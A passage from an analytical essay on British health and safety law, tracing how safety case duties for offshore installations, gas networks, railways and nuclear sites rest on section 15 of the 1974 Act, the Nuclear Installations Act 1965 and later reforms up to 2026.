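The latest change extended safety cases to carbon dioxide storage in rock beneath the seabed and to offshore hydrogen production. Companies are planning projects in both industries, which hardly existed when Parliament passed the 1992 Act. HSE (2026) explained that the existing regulations were written mainly for oil and gas, so they did not apply fully or clearly to these projects. The Order applying the 1974 Act offshore had a similar gap, since it covered the storage of carbon dioxide only as a gas.

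HSE consulted from June to August 2025. People opened the questionnaire more than 2,500 times, but HSE received only 77 responses, mostly from people and companies in the industry. The respondents broadly supported the proposals, and 40 agreed that the rules for pipelines should treat carbon dioxide as a dangerous fluid. Several doubted HSE's cost estimates. HSE had estimated that an accident prevention document for a pipeline would cost about £28,000, while four respondents suggested figures between £40,000 and £200,000. HSE raised its estimate by 25%.

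Ministers laid the amending regulations before Parliament on 11 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026). They came into force on 6 April, before Parliament's 40 days to annul them had passed. Offshore hydrogen producers and carbon storage companies must now have safety cases and emergency arrangements, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. HSE alone accepts these safety cases, presumably because the joint arrangement came from a directive about oil and gas.

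UK Parliament lists the 1974 Act as the only enabling Act for the 2026 regulations. This fits the view that section 15 can support an offshore safety case duty largely on its own. The 1992 Act takes its definition of an offshore installation mainly from a statute on mineral workings, and a platform that only makes hydrogen may well fall outside that definition. If so, the duty to write a safety case for that platform rests on the 1974 Act's original general purposes of protecting workers and others and controlling dangerous substances.

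### Evidence on offshore safety since 1992

In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, HSE found "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". Managers generally supported safety cases, and workers said they felt more confident. HSE estimated that the industry would have spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995, near the bottom of its earlier forecast of £1.2 billion to £2 billion. The findings are encouraging, but HSE was assessing a regime it had designed and was enforcing. A few years was also too short a time to tell whether disasters had become rarer.

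No accident on a British offshore installation since 1988 has killed anything like 167 people, but luck could explain this, because such accidents were rare before the regulations too. If, without safety cases, British waters would have had one disaster on this scale every 25 years on average, at random intervals, the chance of having none in the roughly 33 years since May 1993 would be e^(−33/25), or about 27%.

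Smaller accidents and leaks are frequent enough to give better statistics, but other things changed at the same time. After Piper Alpha, companies had to fit emergency shutdown valves, the number of inspectors rose sharply, and a different department took charge. Managers had also just seen the consequences of a badly controlled repair job. These changes probably all helped, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safety case. It is even harder to credit any improvement to the choice of legal base, since Parliament could have put the same duties in an Act.

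The regime also leaves some dangers largely to other laws. Aviation law, not the platform's safety case, governs the airworthiness of helicopters that carry offshore workers. In April 2009 one such helicopter crashed on its way back from a North Sea platform, killing all 16 people on board.

### Gas networks

Section 2 of the 1992 Act extended the general purposes of the 1974 Act to cover gas and onshore pipelines, as section 1 did for offshore installations. It added three purposes: ensuring that pipelines are properly constructed and safely operated, ensuring that the people who have to respond are told promptly when the contents of a pipeline escape or catch fire, and protecting the public from dangers arising from "the transmission, distribution, supply or use of gas".

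Section 18(1) of the Gas Act 1986 had already extended the 1974 Act to the dangers of piped gas. Ullswater explained that this left out liquefied petroleum gas, which many households keep in tanks or cylinders, so the existing rules did not consistently protect those customers from incompetent installers. The new purpose covered both kinds of supply and replaced section 18(1).

Section 2 also brought the legal standards for gas quality within the scope of section 15. The energy secretary had kept control of the standards for pressure, purity and smell, but Ullswater argued that these were really about safety. If the pressure falls too low, the flame on a cooker or boiler can go out, and gas may then escape into the room and explode. Ministers brought this part of the Act into force on 1 March 1996.

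The government made the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations in 1996, as it was opening household gas supply to competition. British Gas had run the pipes and sold the gas, but several companies would now put gas into the same network. Under the regulations, a company may not convey gas through a network until HSE has accepted its safety case, which must cover matters such as keeping up the pressure and dealing with leaks. If several companies convey gas in one network, there must also be a network emergency co-ordinator with its own accepted safety case. In a shortage, the co-ordinator can direct the companies, for example to cut off large industrial users so that household boilers stay alight.

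As with offshore installations, the original purposes of the 1974 Act could probably have supported the main duty, because the Act already protected the public from risks created by the way a company runs its business, such as a leak from its pipe. The new purpose matters more inside the home, where the person lighting the cooker is not at work and the danger may come from the gas itself. It gave the rules on gas pressure and composition a firmer legal basis and let ministers put them in the same regulations as the safety case. Those regulations apply only to gas that is mainly methane, so the rules on installation and use protect a household with a propane tank, but its supplier does not need a gas network safety case.

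## Railways: a regime made, rebuilt and replaced by regulation

When ministers broke up British Rail, two years before the gas regulations, they faced the same problem of several companies sharing one network. In 1993 Parliament widened the 1974 Act's purposes for railways. Ministers then used section 15 to create a safety case regime in 1994, rebuild it in 2000 and replace it in 2006.

### Many companies on one track

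British Rail controlled the track and signals, ran the trains and managed most of the stations. If its engineers found that a type of wagon was damaging the rails, its managers could stop using the wagon. From April 1994 a new company, Railtrack, controlled the track and signals, and the government began transferring the trains to other companies. By 2000 there were 25 passenger operators, as well as the freight companies.

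A mistake by one company could now kill another company's passengers. Railtrack's signallers relied on drivers trained by other companies, and those drivers relied on signals that Railtrack maintained. The general duties of the 1974 Act applied to each company, but nobody had the job of checking that their arrangements were compatible. For example, a train operator could have told its drivers to wait for the signaller to call after a breakdown, while Railtrack told its signallers to wait for the driver to call. Each procedure might look sensible alone, but together they could leave a train standing unprotected on a busy line.

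### Section 117 of the Railways Act 1993

Section 117 of the Railways Act 1993 followed the model of the Offshore Safety Act 1992 and added two general purposes to the 1974 Act. The first is securing the proper construction and safe operation of transport systems and their vehicles. The second is protecting the public, whether or not they are passengers, from the risks of building and operating those systems. The section covers railways, tramways, trolleybuses and other guided transport. It disregards the usual minimum gauge, so it also covers miniature railways.

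Section 117 also classed all or part of twelve older statutes as "existing statutory provisions". The oldest was an 1839 Act on level crossings and the newest was the Transport and Works Act 1992. As with the older offshore laws, ministers could now repeal or modify these provisions with regulations under section 15.

The Railway Safety (Miscellaneous Provisions) Regulations 1997 made heavy use of this power. According to ORR's *Health and safety laws*, they replaced about 100 prescriptive requirements with five goal-setting duties, on matters such as adequate brakes and keeping trespassers off the line. The guidance on the regulations, which ORR still publishes, lists the repealed provisions and the older railway requirements that remained in force.

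The subsection that adds the new purposes begins "If to any extent they would not do so apart from this subsection". Parliament therefore added the purposes only so far as the 1974 Act did not already include them, without deciding how far that was. This was prudent, because if Parliament had declared that the Act did not cover train safety, a defendant might have used the declaration to challenge earlier uses of the Act against railways.

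The gap was probably small. In 1991 a court fined British Rail £250,000 under the 1974 Act for the 1988 Clapham Junction crash, which killed 35 people, so the Act's general duties did protect passengers. The new purposes may have mattered more for a heritage railway run entirely by volunteers, who are not "at work" as the Act defines it. Even then, a court might still have treated the railway as an undertaking whose risks the Act covered.

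The minister who made the first safety case regulations evidently thought the extension relevant. A footnote to the recital of *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* records that section 117 had extended the general purposes. The footnote does not state that the regulations would have been invalid without the extension, and their main duties could probably have rested on the Act's original purposes.

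### How a new operator got onto the track

Suppose a company wanted to start a passenger service between Leeds and Newcastle in the summer of 1996. The regulations of 1994 set up a chain of acceptance, in which HSE judged Railtrack and Railtrack judged the company:

1. Railtrack, as the infrastructure controller, needed its own safety case, which HSE had to accept. The document had to include the criteria Railtrack would use to judge other companies. Until HSE had accepted it, Railtrack could not accept anyone else's.
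2. The new company wrote its safety case after consulting its safety representatives. It had to set out the main findings of its risk assessment and show, among other things, that its staff were competent and that it could investigate accidents jointly with other operators. It also had to promise in writing to comply with Railtrack's reasonable requests on matters affecting Railtrack's safety duties.
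3. The company sent the document to Railtrack, which had to tell HSE immediately that it had received it. Railtrack then examined the safety case and kept a record of how it had done so.
4. If Railtrack was satisfied, it notified the company and sent HSE a copy of the safety case. The company could not run its first train for at least 28 days after that.
5. If Railtrack refused, it had to give reasons, and the company had 28 days to submit the safety case to the Secretary of State. Unreasonable delay by Railtrack counted as a refusal. The Secretary of State had to take account of the Commission's advice, and could accept the safety case in Railtrack's place, in which case the 28-day wait did not apply.
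6. Once the trains were running, regulation 7 required the company to follow the procedures in its safety case. It had to review the document at least every three years, and send Railtrack any revision that made it materially different.

If part of the route had belonged to another infrastructure controller, the company would have needed that controller's acceptance too. Railtrack could accept a station operator's safety case if it owned the station and controlled all the track serving it. Otherwise HSE decided whether to accept it, after considering the views of whoever controlled the track.

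HSE had to be satisfied with the whole case for health and safety, while Railtrack had to decide whether the company's procedures, combined with those of every other operator on its track, could ensure that Railtrack met its own legal duties. The main argument for the chain was that Railtrack had all the safety cases, so it was well placed to notice conflicting instructions, such as those for a broken-down train.

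Railtrack's test was also narrower. A poor plan for preventing burns in the buffet car gave Railtrack no reason to reject the company's safety case, because the plan did not affect Railtrack's own duties. The regulations did not require HSE to approve that part either. Inspectors could still enforce the general duties, but the service could begin without anyone having judged the whole safety case.

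### Ladbroke Grove and Railtrack's conflict of interest

The train operators paid Railtrack to use the track, so rejecting a safety case could cost Railtrack money. Railtrack also had a reason to be too strict, since it could ask operators for precautions that saved it from spending more on its own signals. A regulator can also be too lenient or too strict, but it does not gain financially from either.

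On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station in London, and collided with a First Great Western express. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400 (Turner, 2024). The government asked Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, to hold a public inquiry under the 1974 Act.

John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, changed the chain of acceptance before Cullen reported. He told the Commons on 22 February 2000 that a parliamentary transport committee and the Health and Safety Commission had both identified a conflict of interest at Railtrack (Hansard, 2000). A team led by his department had then found that the main conflict lay in Railtrack's approval of train operators' safety cases. Train operators had also complained that Railtrack administered the technical standards they had to meet. In his statement, Prescott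 said that a system for stopping trains at red signals, which the industry had not yet installed, would have prevented the crash. He did not claim that the conflict of interest had caused it.

Prescott announced that HSE would take over the acceptance of safety cases. Railtrack's other industry-wide safety work, mainly setting standards, would move into a separate subsidiary with an independent chair and its own accounts. He stressed that ministers could do all this "without awaiting primary legislation". They could change who accepted safety cases by making new regulations, and protect the subsidiary's independence with conditions in Railtrack's licence.

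Some of the bereaved families thought the changes did not go far enough. Public Finance (2000) quoted their representative as saying that Railtrack's commercial and safety roles were incompatible. This was a fair objection to the new company, which Railtrack would still own, but it was weaker against the new rules on safety cases, since Railtrack would no longer make the decision. Prescott agreed that complete separation might be necessary and said he would wait for Cullen's advice.

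The Conservative spokesman, Bernard Jenkin, worried about acting too soon, and quoted a warning from the chairman of the Strategic Rail Authority, a public body that planned the railways, that ministers who changed the safety regime in haste would "repent it at leisure". He also wanted Cullen to consider moving the railway inspectors out of HSE and into a body with the rail regulator, like the Civil Aviation Authority. Prescott could not have done that with safety case regulations alone, but Parliament made a similar change five years later.

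Cullen's inquiry reported in 2001. It led to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, a separate body for setting the industry's standards, which opened in 2003, and to an independent branch for investigating rail accidents, which opened in 2005. By then, HSE had been accepting train operators' safety cases for several years.

### The regulations of 2000

Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, nobody could operate a train or station until HSE had accepted their safety case. In the Leeds example, the company would now send its safety case to HSE and Railtrack at the same time. Railtrack had to have an "assessment body" examine it, then send HSE the results with its own recommendation. HSE had to consider the recommendation but could depart from it if it gave reasons.

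This kept the main advantage of the 1994 system, because Railtrack still checked whether the company's procedures would fit with everyone else's. But Railtrack could no longer block a competitor of an important customer or accept a weak safety case on its own authority. It also could not delay a decision indefinitely, because HSE could set it a deadline of at least 28 days or, after giving reasonable notice, decide without its recommendation.

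The regulations of 2000 also gave HSE more control after acceptance. It could direct an operator to revise its safety case, and could change the normal three-year interval between reviews. At least every 12 months, Railtrack had to commission an audit of its own operations and those of the train and station operators on its network, and send HSE the results. Under the 1994 regulations, operators had arranged their own audits and could use their own employees if they were sufficiently independent of the management system.

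Railtrack's own safety case also needed a report from an assessment body, which Railtrack commissioned. A company that chooses its own assessor may choose a lenient one, so HSE's power to disagree was an important protection.

### Certificates in place of safety cases

A 2004 European directive on railway safety led ministers to replace the safety case regime again. Under *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, a company may not run trains on the mainline railway unless it maintains a safety management system (its organisation and procedures for controlling risk) and holds a current safety certificate. The company that manages the track needs a similar document called a safety authorisation. The regulator issues either document after accepting the company's safety management system.

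The change was smaller than the new name suggests. A safety case already had to describe the management system and show that it was adequate, and a company still cannot run trains without the regulator's approval. The infrastructure controller's position changed more. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) reported that Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack in 2002, was unhappy about losing the rules that made operators comply with its safety case. The department replied that such rules would breach the directive, which required railway companies to co-operate as equals. In twelve years, the infrastructure controller went from deciding on other operators' safety cases, to making recommendations, to having no formal part in approving them.

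Ministers made the main regulations under the 1974 Act, even though those regulations implemented most of the directive. They used the European Communities Act 1972 for a shorter set, which gave train companies fair access to training for drivers and other staff. Such access is mainly a competition matter, so it probably lay outside the 1974 Act's general purposes. Section 15 of the 1974 Act could support most of the railway regime on its own, so the repeal of the 1972 Act after Brexit mattered less for railways than for chemical sites.

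The 2006 regulations also ended the regulator's formal approval of new trains, track and equipment. Instead, operators had to get a competent person to verify the safety of any project that introduced a significant new risk. The Commission thought regulators should give direct approval only in the areas of highest risk, and it did not consider this one of them.

Heritage railways objected strongly because the inspectors' approval had cost most of them nothing. A large heritage railway might have a suitable expert among its volunteers, but a small railway would have to pay for one, and borrowing an expert from another railway could require expensive insurance. Ministers kept the new process but let heritage railways and tramways apply for approval under the old system until 2008. ORR was to use the extra time to test whether insurers would offer affordable cover.

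The Commission conceded less on safety-critical work, such as driving and signalling. Most respondents to its consultation thought the general duty to have a safety management system already covered the competence of these workers. The Commission insisted on separate rules on competence, fitness and fatigue, partly because it thought the public expected them and partly to carry out some of Cullen's recommendations. But it changed the drafting so that the rules would not apply at every step of the supply chain.

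### The transfer to ORR

In July 2004 the government announced that railway safety would move from the Commission and the Executive to the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR), which already regulated access to the track and the charges for using it. Wired-GOV's *The Department for Transport's (DfT) Rail Review* (2004) reports that the Commission's chair, Bill Callaghan, said he was disappointed and that "safety regulation should be independent of its industry". He also wanted any regulator to have effective enforcement powers.

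ORR was not part of the industry, so Callaghan's first point was strongest as a warning about a regulator that deals with the same few companies every day and is also concerned about their costs. But because ORR approves Network Rail's income, it can at least make sure the money covers the safety work it demands. On his second point, ORR could use the same inspectors' powers, notices and prosecutions under the 1974 Act as HSE had.

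Ministers transferred the enforcement of safety law on railways to ORR from 1 April 2006 by making new *Health and Safety (Enforcing Authority for Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems) Regulations* that March, mainly under section 15. But the Commission's duties to develop policy and propose regulations came from the 1974 Act itself, so Parliament transferred those through Schedule 3 of the *Railways Act 2005*.

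The schedule defines "railway safety purposes" as the parts of the 1974 Act's general purposes that concern risks exclusively or primarily relevant to railways and similar systems. These include risks to workers as well as to the public. ORR was to propose regulations for those purposes instead of the Commission. HSE and ORR's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) explains how they divide the work. ORR makes policy on risks such as trains passing red signals, while HSE makes policy on general risks such as noise and heavy lifting. ORR still enforces the rules on those general risks on railways.

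The schedule also changed section 50 of the 1974 Act so that ministers no longer had to consult the Commission before making regulations for railway safety purposes. If they act without a proposal from ORR, or want to change one, they must consult ORR, but the schedule does not require them to consult anyone else. In other industries, ministers who act without a proposal have to consult more widely. ORR must consult the departments and other people it considers appropriate before making a proposal. Unions and train companies will normally have a say at that stage, but railway proposals no longer pass through a board with seats for employers and unions.

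Schedule 3 also stopped the Commission from approving codes of practice on regulations that apply only to railways and similar systems, and it did not give ORR an equivalent power. ORR can issue guidance, but breaching it does not have the special effect in a prosecution that section 17 gives to breaching an approved code.

The schedule lets ministers change the boundary between the two regulators' responsibilities by making regulations that amend the definition of railway safety purposes. They did so in 2006, when they left guided buses and trolleybuses with HSE.

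### Which changes needed an Act

| Change | Instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the general purposes and opening old railway laws to repeal | Railways Act 1993 | Regulations under section 15 cannot enlarge their own enabling power |
| Requiring safety cases | Regulations, 1994 | Within the general purposes |
| Replacing about 100 old requirements | Regulations, 1997 | The 1993 Act had made them open to repeal |
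| Moving acceptance to HSE | Regulations, 2000 | The earlier rule on acceptance was itself in regulations |
| Creating the accident investigation branch | Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003, then regulations | A new body with its own statutory powers |
| Moving policy and proposals to ORR | Railways Act 2005 | The Commission's functions were in the 1974 Act |
| Moving enforcement to ORR | Regulations, 2006 | Section 15 lets ministers name the enforcing authority |
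| Replacing safety cases with certificates | Regulations, 2006 | Within the general purposes |

Parliament therefore debated bills that set the limits of the power and decided which bodies would have the main functions. It left the rest to regulations, which allowed ministers to correct an obvious conflict of interest within months in 2000. But ministers had also created that conflict by regulation, in 1994. A debate on an affirmative motion that year might have drawn attention to it, since a non-specialist could easily question whether a company should approve its own customers.

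### The Railways Bill of 2025

The government introduced a Railways Bill in the Commons on 5 November 2025 and in the Lords on 11 June 2026. It would establish Great British Railways, a publicly owned body that brings track and trains back together, according to the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill*. The Bill was still before Parliament on 9 November 2026, when the government announced an amendment on discounts for veterans.

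The Bill would leave the safety regime largely alone. In a briefing published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, ORR (2025) lists health and safety regulation among the functions that the Bill would not directly affect. The Bill does contain a clause on the safety duty of ministers and ORR, according to the explanatory notes from UK Parliament, but safety management systems would still be approved under the 2006 regulations. ORR is already assessing the systems of train companies as they move into public ownership, and will also examine the arrangements for Great British Railways.

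Great British Railways would reunite much of what privatisation split up, but freight companies and some passenger operators would remain separate and use its track. Under the 1994 regulations, Great British Railways would have judged the safety cases of companies competing with its own trains. Because ORR now issues the certificates, Parliament can combine track and trains again without recreating that conflict of interest.

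## Nuclear sites: a separate licensing Act alongside the 1974 Act

Nuclear operators also have to write safety cases, but this duty comes from conditions in the licence that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, not from regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act. The Robens committee had wanted to include the nuclear Acts in its unified system. The licensing rules were partly included for almost 40 years, until a new Act separated nuclear safety again in 2014.

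### The site licence

Parliament first required licences in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England, and consolidated the law in 1965. Under section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may use a site to install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence for that site. Reactors in vehicles, ships and aircraft are exempt. Ministers can extend the ban to certain other installations, such as plants that store or process nuclear fuel. Breaking the ban in Great Britain carries a sentence of up to two years in prison.

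ONR can grant a licence only to a company or other corporate body, and the holder cannot transfer it. Before granting a licence, ONR must consult the environment agency for the area. It can also require the applicant to notify public bodies such as the local water company, which then have three months to comment. The 1965 Act also makes the licensee liable for damage from a nuclear accident and requires it to have insurance or other funds to pay compensation.

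When it grants a licence, ONR must attach the conditions it considers "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". It can add, change or revoke conditions in writing at any time. They can cover the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant, radiation monitoring, emergencies and discharges from the site. If someone with duties on the site breaches a condition, both that person and the company commit an offence.

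After a licence ends, ONR can still direct the company to prevent harm from radiation given off by anything left on the site. This power lasts until the company's period of responsibility is over.

### How licence conditions require safety cases

The licensing sections of the 1965 Act do not mention safety cases. ONR requires them through a standard set of 36 licence conditions, chiefly conditions 14 and 23. Condition 14 requires the company to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases at every stage from design to decommissioning. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. That safety case must identify the plant's operating limits, such as a maximum temperature, and the company must keep to them.

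A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor can get a licence well before it has a full safety case, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). To get the licence, the company has to show that the site is suitable, that it is a competent organisation, and that it has adequate arrangements for complying with the licence conditions.

The company needs a more detailed document, the pre-construction safety report, before it builds anything that affects nuclear safety. This usually means before it pours the first structural concrete. Clearing the ground does not count. ONR can use the licence conditions to make the company wait for permission at this stage and at later ones, such as starting up the reactor.

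ONR grants the site licence first and then examines the plant's safety case in stages, with the power to stop the project between stages. ONR prefers to grant licences early because the licence conditions then apply while the company is still developing the design. A licence therefore does not show that ONR is satisfied with the safety case, whereas offshore, acceptance of the safety case is itself the permission to start production.

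### Licence conditions compared with section 15 regulations

| | Section 15 regulations | Nuclear licence conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | A minister, usually from a regulator's proposal | ONR |
| Who must comply | Everyone the regulations describe | One company and the people with duties on its site |
| Whom the author must consult | Regulators and, in most cases, other bodies | The environment agency, if the condition affects radioactive waste |
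| Form | Statutory instrument | A written document from ONR |
| Parliament's role | Either House can annul | None |
| How to change the rule | Another statutory instrument | ONR varies or revokes the condition |

Licence conditions are much quicker to make than section 15 regulations. If ONR found that floods could disable the backup generators at one power station, it could attach a new condition within days, whereas regulations would have to go through consultation and Parliament. ONR can deal with companies individually because Great Britain has only about three dozen licensed sites. HSE could not write separate conditions for every factory.

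Licence conditions get less outside scrutiny than regulations. ONR must consider comments from organisations that represent people with duties on a site, such as trade unions, but section 4 does not require it to publish a draft or consult the public. The Lords committees that criticised sub-delegation in 2021 might well object to a regulator writing rules that carry criminal penalties without Parliament ever seeing them.

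One of those committees' main tests is whether the principal aspects of a policy are in the Act, and the 1965 Act does better on this than the 1974 Act. It bans anyone from running a reactor without permission, while the equivalent ban for oil platforms is only in regulations. But the duty to write a safety case, which is arguably just as important, is in regulations for platforms and only in licence conditions for reactors.

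Nuclear companies also have weaker appeal rights, because the right to appeal against licensing decisions in section 44 of the 1974 Act excludes nuclear site licences. A company that objected to a licence condition would normally have to seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether ONR acted lawfully, not whether the condition is good engineering.

### One inspectorate and two Acts, 1975 to 2014

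Parliament listed the licensing sections of the 1965 Act, along with section 22 on reporting dangerous occurrences, in Schedule 1 to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. This made them "existing statutory provisions", which ministers could repeal or modify by regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act. Parliament left out section 2 of the 1965 Act, which concerns permits for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and the sections on liability and insurance.

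Almost at once, ministers used the new power to make the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 etc. (Repeals and Modifications) Regulations 1974, which moved licensing in Great Britain from ministers to HSE in 1975. The nuclear inspectors joined HSE and enforced both Acts. Inspectors could serve an improvement notice under the 1974 Act on a company that breached a licence condition.

Ministers could have used regulations to repeal the licensing sections and create a new licence under paragraph 4 of Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act. Section 1(2) encouraged such replacements. But the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* still listed the same nuclear provisions in March 2014.

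Section 15 was probably wide enough to support a replacement for nuclear licensing, but ministers probably had little reason to make one. The licence already let the regulator stop a plant from operating and make the company justify its plans, and ministers created safety case regulations in other industries largely to get those powers. Replacing the licence would also have been awkward, because the 1965 Act uses it to decide who pays for an accident. The Act's liability rules carry out international agreements, and a new licence under section 15 regulations would have had to fit them.

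### What the Energy Act 2013 changed

In 2011 HSE put its nuclear work into an internal agency called the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The *Energy Act 2013* made ONR a separate statutory body from 1 April 2014, with five purposes:

- nuclear safety
- general health and safety on nuclear sites
- nuclear security
- nuclear safeguards, which are checks that help stop civil nuclear material from being used for weapons
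- the safe and secure transport of radioactive material.

Section 68 of the 2013 Act defines nuclear safety as protecting people from harm by ionising radiation from nuclear sites in Great Britain. Section 69 covers other dangers on those sites and takes its wording largely from the general purposes of the 1974 Act.

Section 74 of the *Energy Act 2013* lets ministers make "nuclear regulations" for safety, security and transport. A separate power now covers safeguards. Schedule 6 lists examples of what nuclear regulations can do, and section 15 of the 1974 Act has a similar schedule. Ministers can use nuclear regulations to give ONR new functions, grant exemptions and even modify the licensing sections of the 1965 Act. They must consult ONR unless they are adopting its proposal unchanged. Ministers must also consult HSE if the regulations would modify health and safety regulations.

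Unlike section 15 regulations, nuclear regulations have to create their own offences, with a maximum of two years' imprisonment. They can also let people sue over a breach.

Ministers could use section 74 to make regulations requiring a safety case, which Parliament would see. They have little practical need to, because the licence conditions already require one.

### How section 15 treats nuclear matters now

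The 2013 Act also narrowed section 15 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* so that ministers would not have two general powers over nuclear safety. Subsection (1A) removes nuclear safety, security, safeguards and the transport of radioactive material from the general purposes that section 15 regulations can serve. For example, a minister cannot use section 15 to specify the thickness of a reactor's containment, because such a rule would protect workers and neighbours by keeping in radiation, which is a nuclear safety purpose.

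On its own, subsection (1A) would have caused problems for ordinary safety rules. For example, a limit on radiation doses for workers in every industry also serves nuclear safety when it applies to reactor workers, so someone could have argued that the minister had to exempt nuclear sites from the limit and repeat it in nuclear regulations.

Subsection (1B) prevents this by allowing health and safety regulations to include a provision even if a minister could have made it for one of the excluded purposes. An example is the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, which ministers made partly under section 15. They protect workers in all industries, as ONR's *Legal framework and regulations* notes, so a hospital radiographer and a reactor engineer come under the same rules.

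Under subsection (1B), a provision is not invalid "merely" because it overlaps with nuclear safety, but it must still serve a general purpose of the 1974 Act that subsection (1A) has not removed. A dose limit for all workers clearly does. A dose limit for reactor workers alone is harder to classify, because it protects people at work but also falls entirely within the definition of nuclear safety, so a careful minister would make it under section 74 of the 2013 Act.

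Subsection (3A) stops ministers from using section 15 to decide who enforces the law on nuclear sites. They could not, for example, give enforcement of ladder safety at Sellafield back to HSE. Subsection (3B) makes an exception for railway safety rules, so regulations can make ORR responsible for enforcing them on a siding where trains collect spent fuel. Subsection (3C) defines a nuclear site.

The major-hazard regulations of 2015 name ONR as an enforcer at nuclear establishments, which seems to conflict with subsection (3A). Ministers also made those regulations under the European Communities Act 1972, which may have provided a legal basis for the clause naming ONR. The clause may also just repeat the division of responsibilities Parliament had already made.

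### One site with a reactor and toxic chemicals

If a company runs a reactor and stores 25 tonnes of a chemical in the most toxic class on the same licensed site, several laws apply, but ONR enforces most of them.

| Danger | Main law | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Licence conditions under the 1965 Act | ONR |
| Leak of the toxic chemical | Major-hazard regulations of 2015 | ONR and the environment agency |
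| Fall from a ladder | General duties in the 1974 Act, and section 15 regulations on work at height | ONR |
| Radiation doses to workers | Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, alongside the licence conditions | ONR |
| Disposal of radioactive waste | Environmental permits | The environment agency |

The company has to write a safety report as well as a nuclear safety case, because 25 tonnes puts the site in the upper tier. The nuclear safety case has to cover a toxic cloud because it could overcome the control room staff and leave nobody to run the reactor. The safety report covers the direct harm the cloud would do to workers, neighbours and the environment.

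The ladder has nothing to do with nuclear safety, and the company has the same duties for it as a warehouse owner would. If the ladder is unsafe, an ONR inspector can serve an improvement notice under the 1974 Act. If the company kept the same ladder in an office in town, the local council would normally enforce the law. ONR takes over enforcement of general health and safety law once it has licensed a site, which is another reason it prefers to grant licences early.

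Some substances, such as uranium hexafluoride, do not fit neatly into these categories. It is used to enrich uranium and is radioactive, but the more urgent danger in a leak is usually chemical, because it reacts with damp air to form a poisonous and corrosive gas. Section 68 of the 2013 Act covers only harm from radiation, and the part of section 69 on dangerous substances excludes "nuclear matter", which probably includes this compound. ONR can still deal with the chemical danger because section 69 also covers the health of workers and neighbours in general terms.

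### Fusion plants do not need a site licence

Fusion plants would release energy by joining light atoms, whereas existing nuclear power stations split heavy ones. The Energy Act 2023 amended the 1965 Act so that, since September 2024, a "fusion energy facility" has not needed a nuclear site licence. The exemption covers a site for producing electricity or heat by fusion, provided the site is not also used for a nuclear reactor.

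The government decided in 2022 that HSE and the environment agencies should continue to regulate fusion. It thought the hazards of fusion were much lower than those of existing nuclear power, partly because a fusion plant cannot have a runaway chain reaction.

The exemption also leaves fusion within section 15. The nuclear safety purposes cover radiation from installations that need a site licence and from nuclear matter on nuclear sites. A fusion plant on a site of its own should fall outside both descriptions, so subsection (1A) would not prevent a minister from regulating it under the 1974 Act.

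A minister could therefore require safety cases for fusion plants under the original general purposes of the 1974 Act, without a new Act. The main reason to do so would be tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel. A commercial plant might hold much more of it than a research machine.

### The 2025 taskforce

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. In its final report that November, the taskforce made 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

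The taskforce thought the system favoured process over safe outcomes and had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. According to the summary of its main findings in *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a civil project could have up to six regulators and a defence project up to eight, with none of them responsible for resolving disagreements. The taskforce also found that regulators were too cautious about risk and took too little account of the cost of delay when deciding what was reasonably practicable, and that many specialists were close to retirement.

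In *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), an article for Innovation News Network, ONR acknowledged the criticism that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity. Their length probably has more to do with what inspectors ask for, and what companies expect them to ask for, than with the 1965 Act. Licence conditions 14 and 23 require safety cases to be adequate but do not require them to be long. ONR can change both inspectors' requests and companies' expectations through guidance and training.

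The criticism about delay is harder to answer with guidance alone. The legal test already takes cost into account, so the expense of a late project should count. But an inspector who asks for one more analysis does not bear that expense, and may well be blamed for an accident.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex attacked the taskforce's evidence in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They objected that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and did not compare nuclear power with other sources of electricity. This is a reasonable complaint about energy policy, but a review of regulation did not have to settle it. Their more relevant criticism is that the taskforce asserted that regulators were too strict without giving evidence readers could easily check, and neglected rare accidents with very serious consequences.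 Such accidents are a large part of the case for regulating nuclear sites separately, so a review that recommends accepting more risk should discuss them in detail.

### What government and Parliament did in 2026

In March 2026 the government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, provided Parliament had passed the necessary legislation. The main proposal is a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would settle disagreements between regulators. The law firm Linklaters reported in *UK nuclear regulatory reform* that the taskforce wanted the Commission by the end of 2027. Another firm, Reed Smith, reported in *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* that the government expects it to be fully working by summer 2028.

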